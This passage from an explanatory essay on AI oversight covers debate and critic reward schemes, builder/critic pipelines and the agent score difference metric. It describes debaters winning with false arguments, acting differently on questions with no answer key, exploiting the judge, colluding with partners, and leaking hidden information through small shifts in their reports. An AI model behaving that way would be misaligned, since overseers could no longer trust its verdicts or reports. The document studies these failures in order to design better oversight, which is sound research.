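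However, A finishes with −2 and would have done better by withholding the kidney tests. If A had proposed X without mentioning the dose, B would have proposed Y at the normal dose. A could then have corrected the dose, and both would have finished with −1. The final plan would be the same, but if the debate ended before A's correction, the patient would get the wrong dose.

### Paying for right verdicts

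When the overseer knows the right answer, it can reward both debaters whenever the judge reaches that answer. If a debater leaves a mistake unchallenged and the judge is misled, both lose the reward.

The answer key is essential. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic and the proposer can both win when the critic agrees. Training that critic to win over an easily persuaded judge would make agreeing with everything its safest policy. An answer key would penalize that policy whenever the proposer was wrong.

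*MADA-RL* (2026) describes training critics with known answers and no judge. Several generators answer a question, and the critic reads their responses before giving its own answer. Leaving aside a term for length, the critic gets 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus twice the generators' average accuracy. If a quarter of the generators were right, the critic scores 1.5 for being right and −0.5 for being wrong. If all were right, it scores 0 or −2. Copying a popular mistake therefore brings a penalty. A right answer always scores 2 more than a wrong one, so the subtraction doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it puts more weight on correct answers to questions that the generators got wrong.

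This critic only has to be right, whereas Bob also had to convince a judge. He was slow to learn how when his reward depended on whether the verdict was right.

Debaters rewarded for right verdicts could use false arguments that happen to lead to the right answer. They might also behave well on practice questions and differently on questions without an answer key. Even when the verdict is right, the reward may not help. If the judge only has to choose between the two treatment plans, both debaters are rewarded when it correctly prefers B's, so neither gains by looking for a better one. To reward that search, the overseer would have to make Y at a reduced dose the right answer, which it can do only on cases that somebody has already solved.

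### Building first and criticising afterwards

The bonus has a limited range because the same debaters have to combine knowledge and expose flaws. An overseer could instead have one group of models build an output together and then have other models look for faults in it.

The builders would share the score the judge gives after the criticism, with no bonus for beating each other, so λ is zero in the condition for combining knowledge. The critics would earn a reward for each fault the judge accepts and nothing for the quality of the output. This makes d zero for them, so any positive reward is enough to make naming a fault worthwhile.

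The second stage also gives builders a reason to find each other's mistakes early. Suppose a flaw would lower the final score by 0.4 if the critics exposed it, while repairing it beforehand would lower the score by 0.1 because the output would look less impressive. Repairing it gives the builders a higher expected score only if the critics have more than a one-in-four chance of exposing it, so weak critics would leave the builders with a reason to hide it.

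The overseer still has to tell real faults from invented ones, and the critics could exploit the judge just as Bob did. Before relying on a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. The critics also need access to the relevant facts. A critic who had seen neither the kidney tests nor the list of medicines could find little wrong with either original plan.

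Builders and critics could also collude, particularly if they meet repeatedly or both gain when the judge accepts the work. Cahyono's experiment suggests that changing partners isn't enough to prevent this. When an agent with no memory replaced one member of a colluding pair and the reward continued, the pair often began colluding again. When the newcomer was a different model, this happened within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work. Critics should therefore have no stake in acceptance, as well as no history with the builders.

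Researchers have tested only parts of this arrangement. Elasky and colleagues tried a single critique of a finished answer, Kenton and colleagues trained a single solver against a critic, and Jiang and colleagues had two models settle on an answer without a separate critic. None of these experiments had models with different private knowledge build an output for others to criticise.

### What to measure

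To compare these rewards, an overseer also needs a measure of success. Most experiments use judge accuracy, which can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be right equally often while providing no oversight.

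They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the protocol once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. If p_T and p_F are the probabilities that the judge gives to the agent's answer in the two runs, the agent score difference is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

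Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their version, based on squared errors, equals twice the difference between p_T and p_F, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| **Judge ignores the agent** | 1.24 |
| **Judge reads one side's argument** | 1.23 |
| **Consultancy, where the judge can question the agent** | 0.28 to 0.37 |

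Debate came first, though only slightly ahead of a judge who ignored the agent. The experiment was small, and the experimenters told the agents to be honest or dishonest. It measured the reward each behaviour would receive but didn't show what training on those rewards would produce.

The same method could measure the incentive to cooperate. An experimenter could instruct a debater to contribute openly in one run and to try to outdo its opponent in another, then compare its rewards. In Young's game with a bonus of 0.5, A would earn 1 by contributing openly and 1.2 by competing. The overseer could tell from the difference of −0.2 that A has a reason to compete even if every verdict is correct.

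A debater can also reveal hidden information without causing wrong verdicts. Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses if the judge finds one that is too far from the truth. The debater can shift each report slightly, by too little to lose, in a direction that depends on some unrelated fact. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist across many rounds, which limits these shifts but gives the judge more work.

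An overseer who wants the best joint output has to measure its quality directly. Suppose B's treatment plan is worth 0.7 out of a possible 1, A's is worse, and B argues honestly for its own plan, which the judge always prefers. Judge accuracy is perfect and the agent score difference is at its maximum, because an honest case for the better plan always wins and a dishonest case for the worse one always loses. An overseer who looked only at these two measures would not learn that a better plan was possible.
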